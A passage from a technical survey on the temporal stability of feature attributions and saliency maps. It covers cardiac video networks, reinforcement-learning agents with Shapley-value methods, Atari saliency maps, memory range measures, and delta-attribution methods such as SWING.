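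The explanations are Grad-CAM maps, which show the image regions that most affected the output. Noh and Chan compared maps from consecutive frames of each five-frame sequence by correlation, by movement of the centre and by overlap of the top 20 per cent. Their fourth measure, the share of the map that falls inside the ventricle, compares it with the anatomy instead of with the next map. The results for the final layers, over 2,552 test samples, include these:

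| Frames apart | Network | Correlation | Movement of centre | Top-20% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | U-Net | 0.991 | 0.608 | 0.996 |
| 1 | ConvLSTM U-Net | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.906 |
| 10 | U-Net | 0.890 | 2.298 | 0.987 |
| 10 | ConvLSTM U-Net | 0.918 | 1.708 | 0.791 |

The ConvLSTM maps are more stable by correlation and movement, but the U-Net maps are more stable by overlap, and by a wider margin. A study that reported only one of these measures could have found either network more stable, depending on which measure it used.

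The disagreement may have causes largely unrelated to stability. Neighbouring ConvLSTM maps come from windows that share four of their five frames, which probably makes the maps more alike. Ties may inflate the U-Net's overlap. About 96 per cent of its map falls inside the ventricle, so if the ventricle covers less than a fifth of the image, the top 20 per cent of pixels must include many with scores at or near zero.

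Both U-Net rows use the same network and explanation method, but the correlation falls from 0.991 to 0.890 when the frames are ten apart. A stability score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the time between frames.

Maps from inside the ConvLSTM networks changed far more. The correlation between neighbouring maps was 0.09 to 0.18 just before the layer that combines the frames and 0.19 to 0.31 just after it. Noh and Chan say they cannot tell whether the changes reflect the network's normal processing of a moving heart or instability in the explanations, and they propose comparing the maps with an independent measurement of the heart's motion. Grad-CAM needs a target outline for each frame, but experts had drawn only two per video. A separate network supplied the rest, so its errors could also have changed the maps.

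### Subtracting the noise floor

Grad-CAM returns the same map each time it runs on the same network, input and target, so random sampling explains none of these differences. For a method such as SHAP, the experimenter can estimate the noise floor by comparing an explanation with M reruns. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, call the average similarity "repeatability":

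(1/M) Σ_m sim(e, e^(m))

where e is the original explanation and e^(m) the mth rerun. The similarity has to be the one that will later compare neighbouring timesteps, because the noise floor can look entirely different under another. Schiller and colleagues explained which of 11 inputs made a network uncertain about the quality of a wine. For SHAP, the cosine similarity between reruns was 0.964, but the correlation between the rankings was 0.005. SHAP had given all the inputs nearly equal scores, as in the last row of the first table, so the lists looked alike while their order was practically random. Integrated gradients, a method without random sampling, got about 0.97 or higher on both measures. Some of the variation came from the network's uncertainty estimate, which is itself random.

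With squared differences, the noise can simply be subtracted. If the noise at the two steps is independent, it adds its variance from both steps to the expected squared difference. Two reruns at step t differ by twice the variance at that step. Writing N_t for the average squared difference between reruns at step t, the estimate of the real change is

‖e_(t+1) − e_t‖² − (N_t + N_(t+1))/2

Subtracting the noise floor from the measured change can give a negative value when nothing has changed. Negative values should be kept when averaging over steps, because replacing them with zero would bias the average upwards. Subtraction does not work as well for absolute differences. For example, if a score changes by 0.3 and the noise at each step is symmetric and never exceeds 0.05, the noise cancels out on average, so subtracting a floor makes the estimate too small.

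Noise lowers the measured correlation between successive explanations. If repeated runs of the explanation method correlate at ρ_t for step t and ρ_(t+1) for step t+1, the usual correction divides the measured correlation by √(ρ_t ρ_(t+1)). A correlation of 0.72 between neighbouring steps becomes 0.9 if reruns at each step correlate at 0.8. The correction assumes that each explanation is signal plus independent noise. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tests whether attributions from open language models can stand in for those of closed ones, and uses the same assumption to calculate the highest agreement to expect. In that study, noise accounted for almost none of the disagreement.

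Overlap scores are easier to interpret when compared with the score for two unrelated explanations. Two random selections of 20 per cent of the pixels share 4 per cent of the image and together cover 36 per cent, so their overlap is about 0.11. Noh and Chan's overlaps for the inner ConvLSTM layers were not far above that, between 0.18 and 0.30. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) computes such a baseline by shuffling the scores within each sample.

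Shuffling individual pixels probably makes the baseline too low, because real maps consist of connected regions that often lie near the centre. *Surrogate Fidelity* uses stricter shuffles that swap only prompt parts that have the same role and position. When the shuffle also kept the models' answers the same, some agreement remained. Most of this remaining agreement came from the question, because deleting any question moves both models away from their answers. For an agent, one could compare e_t with explanations from unrelated timesteps at which it took the same action.

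### Allowing for real change

When an explanation changes by more than the noise floor, the experimenter can judge the change by also recording how much the input, the internal activation and the action changed. Plotting these changes separately is often safer than dividing one by another, because a ratio can become enormous, as it did for the car that brakes at ten metres.

*Discriminative feature encoding for intrinsic image decomposition* (2022) scores processed video with exp(−|R − 1|), where R is the change in the processed video divided by the change in the original. The score is highest when the two change by the same amount. An output that never changes scores exp(−1), or about 0.37, while Sengupta and colleagues' temporal measure gives a constant explanation a perfect 1. But comparing the two amounts of change makes sense only because both videos consist of brightness values. To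 use the score for explanations, someone would first have to decide how much attributions should change for a given change in the input.

Moving objects cause another problem. If a pedestrian crosses the image and the saliency map follows, a pixel-by-pixel comparison registers a large change even though the explanation is the pedestrian throughout. *Learning Blind Video Temporal Consistency* (2018) deals with this in ordinary video by aligning the frames before comparing them:

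Σ_p M_t(p) ‖V_t(p) − V̂_(t+1)(p)‖² / Σ_p M_t(p)

Here V̂_(t+1) is the next frame with its pixels shifted back to their positions in frame t, using an estimate of their motion called optical flow. M_t is 1 for pixels visible in both frames and 0 for the others. For explanations, one would estimate the flow from the camera images and apply it to the saliency maps.

*Toward Accurate and Temporally Consistent Video Restoration from Raw Data* (2023) notes that aligning frames with estimated flow leaves some error even in real video, because brightness varies and the flow estimate contains mistakes. Its measure subtracts the error that remains between the true frames. Saliency maps have no true version from which to calculate this correction, so some of the alignment error stays in the score.

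Lists of inputs can need alignment too. When another car cuts in, the "gap" input starts to refer to a different vehicle, so an unchanged score no longer means the agent is reacting to the same vehicle.

### Several lags and single switches

Comparing only neighbouring steps can miss slow change. The average difference at lag k is

D(k) = (1/(T − k)) Σ_(t=1…T−k) d(e_t, e_(t+k))

An explanation that alternates between two states has a large D(1) and a D(2) of zero, while one that drifts has a small D(1) and a much larger D(100). *Blind Video Temporal Consistency via Deep Video Prior* (2020) compares each frame with both the previous frame and the first, which detects drift with little extra computation.

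Luo and colleagues look at lags from 1 to 512 tokens. They take the projection p_t of the model's activation onto a feature's direction and calculate how much of its rise remains τ tokens after the feature was active:

R(τ) = (E[p_(t+τ) | z_t > 0] − E[p_t]) / (E[p_t | z_t > 0] − E[p_t])

E is the average over tokens. R(τ) is 1 when the whole rise remains and 0 when the projection is back to its usual level. Luo and colleagues repeat the measurement on text made by joining sentences from different documents, to separate the effect of a continuing topic from that of ordinary sentence structure. A high R(τ) doesn't rule out flicker, because the projection can stay high while the feature drops below the cutoff and returns.

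Averaging over an episode creates a further difficulty. Sengupta and colleagues define their temporal measure as

1 / (1 + D(1))

In their experiments, the ranking of explanation methods hardly depended on the distance used for d. But suppose a car's attributions are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for the first half of an 800-step episode and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) for the rest. With the mean absolute difference as d, D(1) is 0.2 divided by 799 comparisons, or 0.00025, and the measure is 0.9997. The average correlation is 0.999. If another car's scores fluctuate by 0.001 at every step, its D(1) is four times as high, so it counts as less stable than the car that began to act on a different basis.

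The switch is obvious in a plot of d(e_t, e_(t+1)) against time, with the agent's actions underneath. The largest single difference would also reveal it, but in a long episode the largest difference is often due to noise. If differences between reruns exceed the threshold 1 per cent of the time, about eight of the 799 comparisons will exceed it even if nothing changes. An experimenter can set a higher threshold for long episodes, or rerun the explanations on both sides of each suspected switch and see whether the difference remains.

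## Input attributions over reinforcement-learning episodes

An attribution can change abruptly from one timestep to the next simply because the agent's action changed. Many attributions for reinforcement-learning agents are based on Shapley values, which must change in this case because they sum to the difference between the agent's output and a baseline output.

### Shapley values and the sum identity

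Lloyd Shapley introduced his rule for dividing a payout among players in 1953. Imagine that the players join a game one at a time and that each gets credit for the increase in the payout when they join. A player's Shapley value is this credit averaged over all possible orders of joining:

φ_i = Σ_(C ⊆ N∖{i}) [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · (v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C))

N is the set of all n players, C is any group without player i, and v(C) is the payout C would earn. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has two. Any two parties can pass a vote and none can do so alone, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

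To explain a policy, we treat its inputs as the players and its action as the payout. Then v(C) is the action the policy would take if it knew only the inputs in C. An exact calculation needs v for all 2^n groups, or about 134 million for a robot with 27 inputs, so SHAP approximates it. The variant that Engelhardt and colleagues used, KernelSHAP, draws a sample of groups. For each group it keeps the actual values of the inputs in the group, fills in the others from the background data and records the resulting action. It then fits a linear model to these actions:

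g(z) = φ_0 + Σ_i φ_i z_i

Here z_i is 1 if input i was in the group and 0 if it was not, and very small and very large groups count most in the fit. The coefficients φ_i are the scores, and φ_0 is the average action over the background data, ā. As with Liessner and colleagues' car, the scores and this average add up to the action at each timestep t:

a_t = ā + Σ_i φ_t,i

The average is the same at every timestep, so it cancels out when we subtract one timestep from the next:

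Σ_i (φ_(t+1),i − φ_t,i) = a_(t+1) − a_t

The changes in the scores therefore sum to the change in the action. If a car goes from accelerating at 2 metres per second squared to braking at −4, the scores must fall by a total of 6, so Shapley values cannot be smooth at that step. The identity does not determine which scores fall, and it allows one score to rise and another to fall by the same amount while the action stays the same. Such a change deserves more attention than a jump that accompanies a change in the action.

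Consider a policy with two inputs, both zero on average:

action = 0.8·x1 + 0.1·x2

For a linear policy, an input's score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. In this example, x1 has a weight of 0.8 and an average of 0. If x1 goes from 0.5 to −0.5 while x2 stays at 0.2, the action goes from 0.42 to −0.38. The score of x1 flips from 0.4 to −0.4, because it measures how far the current value of x1 moves the action from its average. The gradient with respect to x1 stays at 0.8, because a small change in x1 would still change the action by the same amount.

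Yet the cosine similarity between the two lists of scores is −0.995, close to a complete reversal. Taking absolute values would make the lists identical. If x1 passes through zero in between, its score is briefly zero and x2 becomes the top-ranked input, even though x1 has eight times the weight of x2.

### Six control tasks

Engelhardt and colleagues tested SHAP on agents trained for six simulated tasks. One agent lands a spacecraft (LunarLander) and the others move robots (Swimmer, Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant). The agents have 8 to 27 inputs and 2 to 8 outputs, such as the torques at a robot's joints. SHAP scores the inputs separately for each output.

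To find out how much background data SHAP needs, researchers recorded ten episodes per agent and reduced the observations to between 1 and 100, either by drawing them at random or by grouping similar ones and keeping the centre of each cluster. They measured the error against scores computed with 1,000 background observations. With random draws, the error was roughly proportional to 1/√N for N observations, so four times as much data roughly halved it. Cluster centres gave lower errors. For Swimmer, the fitted curves imply an error of about 0.024 standard deviations of the action with 100 random observations and 0.003 with 100 cluster centres.

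Engelhardt and colleagues concluded that five background observations were enough, because the error was then well below the standard deviation of the scores. This criterion is probably too lenient for comparing neighbouring timesteps, whose scores tend to differ by much less than scores from different parts of an episode. But both timesteps use the same background data, so some of the error should cancel out. The advantage of clustering may not hold for every agent, since cluster averages often changed the leading inputs in Hwang and colleagues' lending data.

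A second experiment compared each input's importance with the agent's return, or total reward, when that input was hidden. Importance was the average absolute score, adjusted for the range of each output. Each input was hidden by replacing it with its average value, and the agent was then run for 100 episodes.

| Task | Correlation between importance and return with the input hidden |
|---|---|
| Swimmer | −0.91 |
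| LunarLander | −0.83 |
| Walker2d | −0.69 |
| Ant | −0.56 |
| HalfCheetah | −0.53 |
| Hopper | −0.04 |

A negative correlation means the agent did worse without the inputs that SHAP ranked as important. Hopper is the exception because hiding any input made the agent's performance collapse by almost the same amount. When Engelhardt and colleagues trained new Hopper agents without one of the inputs, most earned around 3,000 or more, compared with about 3,660 for the original agent. Most of the inputs were therefore necessary for the original agent but not for the task.

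In the other tasks, some inputs with low importance were also crucial. Without them, the robot fell over or left the range of states that the simulator allows. Hiding several inputs that mattered little individually often caused a complete breakdown. These results do not prove that the scores are wrong about the actions, because SHAP measures only how much an input contributes to a torque, and even a small contribution may decide whether a robot stays upright.

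The last experiment followed the scores of a Swimmer agent for about 70 timesteps, or roughly two strokes. For one of its two rotors, the sideways velocity of the robot's tip has a large positive score until about timestep 10 and a large negative one afterwards, with another steep change around timestep 25. The rotor's action jumps at the same moments, and the velocity makes a large contribution with the same sign as the action throughout, just as x1 does in the linear example. Engelhardt and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that the velocity's importance changed drastically.

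They add that an input with a large contribution must jump along with the action. The identity alone does not guarantee this, since the contribution could have shifted to another input. A simple check is to plot each score against the value of its input instead of against time. If the points from before and after the jump lie on one curve, the policy probably still responds to the input as it did before. In the linear example, they would lie on a line with a slope of 0.8. Interactions between inputs scatter the points, so a poor fit would be harder to interpret. Some newer methods avoid the problem by attributing the change in the action directly.

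### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

The Hopper result illustrates why Beechey and colleagues distinguish behaviour from outcomes and predictions. Their framework, called SVERL, uses a different v(C) for each target:

- For behaviour, v(C) is the probability that the agent takes a given action when it knows only the inputs in C. For continuous actions, it is the expected action.
- For outcome, it is the expected return if the agent has to act on those inputs alone in the current state but sees everything in all other states.
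- For prediction, it is the return that an observer would expect after seeing only those inputs, while the agent itself acts as usual.

Their main example is a car that follows road signs showing the direction and distance to its destination. The sign at the first junction points right and gives 10 miles, and the one at the second points left and gives 2 miles. At the first junction, either turn leads to the destination by an equally long route. A wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map. Each turn costs 1 point and arriving earns 10. The direction has the following scores, and the distance has the same ones:

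| Junction | Behaviour (turn taken) | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

All three series are correct, although only the behaviour scores are constant, because the sign determines the turn at both junctions. The outcome score is zero at the first junction because the turn does not affect the outcome there. At the second, a car that could not see the sign would turn at random and expect 4 points instead of 9, and the two inputs share the difference. The prediction scores change sign because the expected return is 8 at the first junction and 9 at the second, on either side of the 8.5 average.

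Even the behaviour scores are constant only because they refer to the turn the car actually took. Scores for the probability of turning right change from 0.25 to −0.25 as that probability drops from 1 to 0, consistent with the sum identity.

Beechey and colleagues' method would give the distance half the credit even if the policy ignored it, because the method fills in missing inputs only with values from states that match the known ones, and on this route the direction can be inferred from the distance. SHAP fills in missing inputs without requiring a match. If the car followed only the arrow, SHAP would give the direction 0.5 and the distance nothing, but it would also query the policy about signs that don't exist, such as a left arrow at 10 miles. Beechey and colleagues' method avoids such queries, but its scores depend on where the agent goes. If the car also started taking other routes,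 the scores at the first junction could change even if its response to that sign stayed the same.

Attributions for the three targets also differ within a short game of Mastermind, in which an agent has three attempts to guess a two-letter code of As and Bs. On the first move, the empty board contributes strongly to the agent's choice of AA and lowers the predicted return, but has no effect on the outcome because every first guess is equally good. The agent then learns that one letter is in the right place. This clue contributes to the second guess and its outcome, but lowers the prediction because a different clue would have revealed the code. On the last move, the earlier guess and its clues get high scores for all three targets.

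Confusing these targets can make a steady agent look erratic. Some earlier studies tried to explain an agent by applying SHAP to its value function, which estimates its future return. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) shows the problem with a small grid in which the best move is always north. In the lower row, the vertical position has a score of −0.5 because the expected return there is below average. After one move north, the score is +0.5. The agent goes north both times and would do so without knowing its position.

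Averaging behaviour scores over time does not give a usable summary either, because each input's average score is zero over the states the agent visits, as Beechey and colleagues prove in their later framework. In the linear example, the positive and negative scores of x1 cancel out. Engelhardt and colleagues' importance measure avoids this by ignoring the signs.

SVERL scores can be computed exactly only for small problems, so Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train one neural network to estimate v(C) and another to output the scores. In a version of Mastermind with 8 inputs and 53 states, where they could calculate the exact values, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. Training also converged in a version with 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states, but there they had no exact values to compare against. In the small version,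 replacing the first network with single random samples halved the training time and made the scores more accurate.

The network's scores don't automatically add up to the right total, so a final step divides any discrepancy equally among the inputs. The total is then correct even if the individual scores are wrong, and an error in one score affects all the others. If every score shifts by a similar amount between two timesteps, this correction may be the cause.

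The explanation can also lag behind a policy that is still learning. When the agent suddenly improved, errors rose sharply with one or two updates of the explanation networks per policy update, but stayed relatively low with ten. A change in the scores during training may therefore come from the explanation networks catching up with an earlier change in the policy.

### Saliency maps for Atari games

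Agents that play video games often take pixels as input. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) blurred one small patch of the screen at a time and recorded how much the policy's output changed. Played as a video, the resulting maps seem to show the agent's attention moving from one object to another.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that researchers had tested only 7 per cent of the claims they based on saliency maps. Atrey and colleagues tested some claims themselves by editing the games. In Breakout, where the player uses a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, saliency seemed to concentrate on a tunnel through the wall once the agent had opened one. When they moved the tunnel, the saliency pattern did not reliably move with it. The timing had suggested that the agent was responding to the tunnel, but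 the tunnel's location may have produced the pattern.

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2021) object in *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* that these tests do not work for agents with memory and that they measure saliency maps against what humans consider important. The first objection identifies a real limitation, but the second is less convincing, because a claim that the agent watches the tunnel uses human concepts and has to be tested in those terms.

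Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combine saliency maps with behavioural tests. Their "attention trajectories" follow saliency over training, not over an episode. At successive stages of training, they calculate how much of the saliency falls on each object in a fixed set of 50 game images. Because the images never change, any change in the result must come from the network's weights. Within an episode, the weights are fixed and the images change, so the study's averages cannot show whether a trained agent shifts its attention from the ball to the paddle during a game.

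Beylier and colleagues compared Breakout agents trained with four standard algorithms, DQN, QR-DQN, A2C and PPO. Early in training, saliency moved from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle in all the agents, before their scores had noticeably improved. Later, about 60 per cent of it returned to the bricks in the DQN and QR-DQN agents, compared with about 20 per cent in the A2C and PPO agents. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the wall and the score display had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The heavy reliance of DQN and QR-DQN on the bricks also appeared with three other saliency methods.

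In another experiment, as a simulated arm learned to park a remote-controlled car with a joystick, saliency moved from the arm's sense of its own position to vision. Beylier and colleagues describe a "reaching phase" followed by a "completion phase". These are stages of learning the task, so the result does not show that a trained agent switches from one sense to the other each time it parks.

### When the reason lies in the past

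If an agent has memory, its action depends on the internal state m_t as well as on the current observation. Suppose that SHAP varies the observation but leaves the memory as it is. The average action then depends on the memory too, so it no longer cancels out between timesteps:

a_(t+1) − a_t = (ā_(t+1) − ā_t) + Σ_i (φ_(t+1),i − φ_t,i)

An attribution of the current observation can now mislead in two ways. If the action is 0.8·x + m, a change in the memory m changes the action but not the score of x. If the action is m·x and x averages zero, a fall in m from 0.8 to 0.2 reduces the score of x from 0.4 to 0.1, even if x stays at 0.5. Identical observations can then rightly have different explanations, as with the car waiting behind a lorry.

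Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, propose a measure of how far back an agent's reasons lie. Over a window of T timesteps, they calculate how strongly each output responds to small changes in each earlier observation. The weight w_t is the average strength of the response to observation o_t over all later outputs, and the temporal range is the weighted average lag:

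ρ = Σ_t w_t (T − t) / Σ_t w_t

If the observations one, two and ten steps before the end have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the range is 2.2 steps. The formula leaves out each observation's influence on the action at the same step. A policy that depends almost entirely on the current observation and very slightly on one from ten steps ago can therefore have a range of ten.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested four types of network with memory. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart and hardly needs memory, the range was about 2 steps for a GRU and 10 to 12 for the other three. One of those three, an LSTM, still achieved its best return when its memory was rebuilt from the latest observation alone, so a long range does not mean that the agent needs a long history to do well.

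They also used tasks in which the agent has to repeat the observation from exactly k steps ago. For k = 10 the range was 12 to 17, but for k = 1 it was still 8 to 12. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute the tendency to overestimate to slowly fading memory in some of the networks. The formula itself probably contributes, because it measures every lag to the end of the window, even for outputs that come much earlier. For a perfect policy that repeats the previous observation at every step, w_t is proportional to 1/(T − t), so the range is

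(T − 1) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(T − 1))

or about 10.9 steps for a window of 50. The correct answer of 1 results only if the final output alone counts.

The range is more useful as an upper limit on the history an agent needs. In one test, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gave larger networks only as many recent observations as the range suggested, then half as many. For k = 10, performance on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.98 with 18 observations and 0.05 with nine, but nine observations could not have included the one the agent had to repeat. For k = 3, performance was 0.97 with 14 observations and still 0.84 with seven. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues leave tracking the range from one decision to the next for future work. Tracking it could show when an attribution of the current observation is likely to miss the cause.

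The method of Shi and colleagues extends the attribution only a few frames into the past. Their Atari agents receive the latest four frames and also have a recurrent memory. A separate network produces a mask that multiplies each pixel in these frames by a number between 0 and 1. Shi and colleagues train this network on recorded episodes of 64 steps to hide as much of the picture as possible while keeping the agent's actions and value estimates close to the originals. The training objective adds up the errors over the whole episode but doesn't penalise differences between masks at neighbouring steps. Shi and colleagues call what remains visible "causal" in the sense of Granger causality, in which a cause is something that helps to predict its effects.

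In a driving game, the masks highlighted cars in the latest two frames, probably because two views of a car reveal its speed. The cars in a frame faded from the masks as the frame grew older. This change between explanations is expected, even though the frame itself stays the same. Shi and colleagues caution that the fainter frames may still matter, since the strength of the highlighting depends on how strongly the training favours small masks.

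To compare methods, Shi and colleagues trained new policies that could see only the highlighted pixels. In the driving game Enduro, these policies scored 2,903 points with their own masks, 1,741 with a blurring method and 819 with gradients. The highlighted pixels evidently contain enough information to play well, but a new policy may use them differently from the original agent.

The network that produces the masks has no memory, so the same four frames always give the same mask. If the agent responds differently to those frames because of something it saw earlier, the explanation stays the same when it should change.

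## Attribution methods that take time into account

The attributions in the previous section explain one action at a time, and any comparison between timesteps comes afterwards. Other methods build time into the explanation. Some attribute the change between two outputs instead of the outputs themselves. Others compute the scores for a whole sequence together, so the scores must be consistent with one another. A third group explains an action by what the agent can expect to happen at particular later times. Most of the evidence on the first two approaches comes from hospital records, server sensors and video rather than from agents.

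### Integrated gradients

For the car that brakes at ten metres, the gradient was zero for the only input that mattered. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), avoids this problem by collecting gradients along a path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline x′, such as an input of zeros, to the actual input x. The score of input i is

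φ_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫_0^1 ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

and the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

Suppose the car's action falls linearly from 0 at a gap of 11 metres to −4 at 10 metres and stays at −4 for shorter gaps. At 9.9 metres the gradient is zero. But integrating the gradient along a path from a baseline of 30 metres attributes the full −4 to the gap, because the path crosses the range where braking sets in.

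Software approximates the integral with a limited number of points, which can make an explanation jump when it should stay steady. With 50 points between 30 and 9.9 metres, two fall between 11 and 10 metres, and the score is −3.2. One timestep later the gap is 9.7 metres, the points have shifted slightly, three fall in that range, and the score is −4.9. The car brakes at exactly −4 both times. Using more points would reveal the error, and so would checking completeness, since neither score matches the action.

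### Attributing the change between two predictions

*Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) considers networks that monitor hospital patients. At each timestep the network takes the last W observations and updates its estimate of the patient's risk. In a made-up example, the estimated risk of sepsis rises from 10 to 90 per cent and then falls to 70. An ordinary attribution at the last step would highlight whatever keeps the estimate high, but a doctor may want to know what caused the 20-point fall. *DeltaSHAP* (2025) uses Shapley values to explain such changes.

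The obvious approach is to subtract the earlier scores from the later ones. For SHAP, or for integrated gradients with a fixed baseline, the differences add up to the change in the output, as in the sum identity of the previous section. Other methods give no such guarantee. Kim and colleagues therefore define a new function whose output is the change itself:

g = f(window at T2) − f(window at T1)

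Any attribution method can then explain g like an ordinary model. Explaining g directly made a large difference for Dynamask, which learns a mask over the input. When the experimenters removed the 50 points Dynamask ranked highest, the output of g changed by a total of 0.00014 if the ranking came from subtraction and 0.01172 if it came from explaining g.

Their own method, Shifted Window Integrated Gradients (SWING), changes the path. A window of zeros may not resemble any real patient, and neither may the mixtures between it and the actual window. SWING uses recorded windows instead:

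1. It takes two baselines, the window that ended one step before T1 and the window that ended one step before T2.
2. It draws a path from each baseline to each of the two windows it is comparing. A path that spans several timesteps passes through the recorded windows in between.
3. It averages the integrated gradients over the two paths that lead to the later window, and subtracts the average for the two paths that lead to the earlier one.

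In symbols, with φ^(i→j) for the integrated gradients along the path from baseline i to window j,

φ_SWING = ½ [(φ^(1→2) + φ^(2→2)) − (φ^(1→1) + φ^(2→1))]

and the scores sum to the change in the output.

For neighbouring timesteps, most of this cancels. The second baseline is the earlier window itself, so the path between them has no length, and the path from the first baseline to the later window passes through the earlier one. An input's scores, summed over the whole window, equal its integrated gradient along the straight line from the earlier window to the later one. In effect, SWING divides the change in the output among the inputs that changed.

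As a result, SWING gives every input a total of zero when nothing moves, as when a car waits with its brakes on behind a lorry, however important the lorry is. It is also normal for scores to reverse from one step to the next, for instance when the gap to the lorry shrinks and then grows. The stability measures from earlier sections therefore make little sense for a series of SWING explanations.

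Adding up the scores for each change over an episode gives a running explanation of the action itself. The running scores have the right total, but how that total is divided among the inputs depends on the path they took. Suppose a policy's action is x1·x2 and both inputs start at zero. Then x1 rises to 1, x2 rises to 1, x1 returns to zero, and x2 returns to zero, in that order. The action rises when x2 rises and falls when x1 falls, so x2 ends with a running score of +1 and x1 with −1, even though the observation and the action are the same as at the start, when both scores were zero.

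Kim and colleagues compared SWING with 14 other methods on several datasets. In the main test, a network predicted from intensive-care records whether a patient would die within 24 hours. The experimenters removed the 50 highest-ranked points one at a time and added up the resulting changes in g, which should be large. They then did the same with the 50 lowest-ranked points, for which the changes should be small. The results, in thousandths, include these:

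| Timesteps between predictions | Method | Highest-ranked points removed | Lowest-ranked points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated gradients | 13.4 | 33.6 |
| 1 | SWING | 23.9 | 17.8 |
| 24 | Integrated gradients | 45.8 | 103.5 |
| 24 | SWING | 41.1 | 60.3 |

For neighbouring timesteps, SWING beat all the other methods on both tests, and did so again on a sepsis dataset. Over 24 timesteps, it was still the best at identifying unimportant points, but plain integrated gradients was better at identifying important ones.

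These results depend on how one removes a point. Kim and colleagues replaced each value with the previous one in the series, because zeros and averages made the input look much less like real data. For neighbouring timesteps, SWING's path also begins at the previous value. If a value has not changed since the last step, SWING gives it little or no credit, and replacing it has no effect. The test and SWING both use the previous value to represent the absence of the current one, which probably favours SWING.

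A later test used a different replacement and got a different result. In *AdaptiveDeltaXAI*, Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues (2026) explained changes in the score of a network that detects anomalies in server temperatures. They replaced the values each method ranked highest with the training average, which should shrink the change in score if the ranking is good. Over 50 cases, the change shrank by an average of 0.026 for KernelSHAP and 0.024 for integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. For SWING it grew by 0.015, the worst result of the five methods. This test may be biased too, because the zero baseline is the same average used as the replacement. It also covered only one training run, and its version of SWING started paths five steps back instead of one. Still, the two studies together give little reason to think that SWING is more faithful in general.

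### Deciding when to recompute

An explanation for every timestep can be expensive. Rajkumar and colleagues needed about 60 milliseconds for each SWING explanation, compared with 13 for ordinary integrated gradients. Their system computes a new one only when something seems to have happened. It keeps a running average μ of the anomaly score and a running average σ of the score's distance from μ, and recomputes the explanation if

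|s_t − μ_(t−1)| > k·σ_(t−1)

where s_t is the current score and k is 2.5 for the temperature data. It also recomputes if the inputs change by an unusual amount or if the last explanation is 60 timesteps old. In between, it displays the last explanation, fading it by 3 per cent per step and labelling it as old.

On a simulated 48-hour stream with a reading every ten seconds, the system computed new explanations at 8.09 per cent of timesteps for temperature and 4.63 per cent for power. In a separate timing test, it recomputed them at 16.8 per cent of 101 timesteps, and the average computation time fell from 62.6 to 9.75 milliseconds.

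Rajkumar and colleagues also checked whether the new explanations came at useful moments. In recordings from three real servers, a simpler version of the rule triggered at least one new explanation during each of 30 anomalies. The same number of explanations at regular intervals covered 25 of them. On another public dataset, the simpler rule covered 54 of 72 anomalies and regular intervals covered 38.

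The rule misses steady change. If the score rises by c at every step and the running averages give the newest value a weight of 0.05, μ eventually trails the score by c/0.05 = 20c. But σ also approaches 20c, so the distance never exceeds 2.5σ, however steep the rise. The check on the inputs has a similar weakness, because it compares the latest change with the usual change. Once a drift is regular, only the age limit is certain to produce a new explanation, after about ten minutes in this stream.

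The system can also miss cases where the output stays the same but the reasons for it change, which matter a great deal for an agent. If one fault clears just as another begins, the anomaly score may hardly move, and the display keeps showing the old fault. The display looks very stable, but a stability measure applied to it would mostly measure the refresh rule. The old scores also no longer satisfy completeness, because they add up to an earlier change.

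### Time-consistent Shapley values

Partners in a project that lasts several years need a way to divide the proceeds so that nobody gains by renegotiating halfway through. Game theorists call a schedule of payments time-consistent if, at every time t, what player i has already received plus what the player can still expect equals the original share:

Σ_(w=0…t−1) β(w, i) + φ(t, i) = φ(0, i)

Here β(w, i) is the payment to player i at time w and φ(t, i) is the player's Shapley value in the part of the game that remains. Each payment must therefore be the drop in the remaining value:

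β(t, i) = φ(t, i) − φ(t + 1, i)

*Feature Importance for Time Series Data* (Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni, 2022) applies this idea to networks that read a window of past values. It treats each input, with its whole history, as one player. The method first computes each input's total value by hiding and revealing entire histories. It then fixes the oldest part of the window at its recorded values, computes what the rest contributes, and repeats this as the fixed part grows by one timestep at a time. An input's score for a timestep is the drop in its value when that timestep is fixed. With seven inputs and ten timesteps, the method considers 10·2⁷ = 1,280 combinations, compared with 2⁷⁰ if each input at each timestep were a separate player.

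Time-consistent scores can change sharply from one timestep to the next. If an input's remaining value goes from 6 to 5, 1 and 0, its scores are 1, 4 and 1. If it goes from 6 to −10, 6 and 0, the scores are 16, −16 and 6. Both sets add up to 6 and satisfy the equation, which holds for any series of remaining values. In a test on a household's electricity use, the time-consistent scores spiked more than those of an ordinary SHAP variant, and the spikes occurred in different places depending on the timestep. Villani and colleagues did not test which scores were more faithful.

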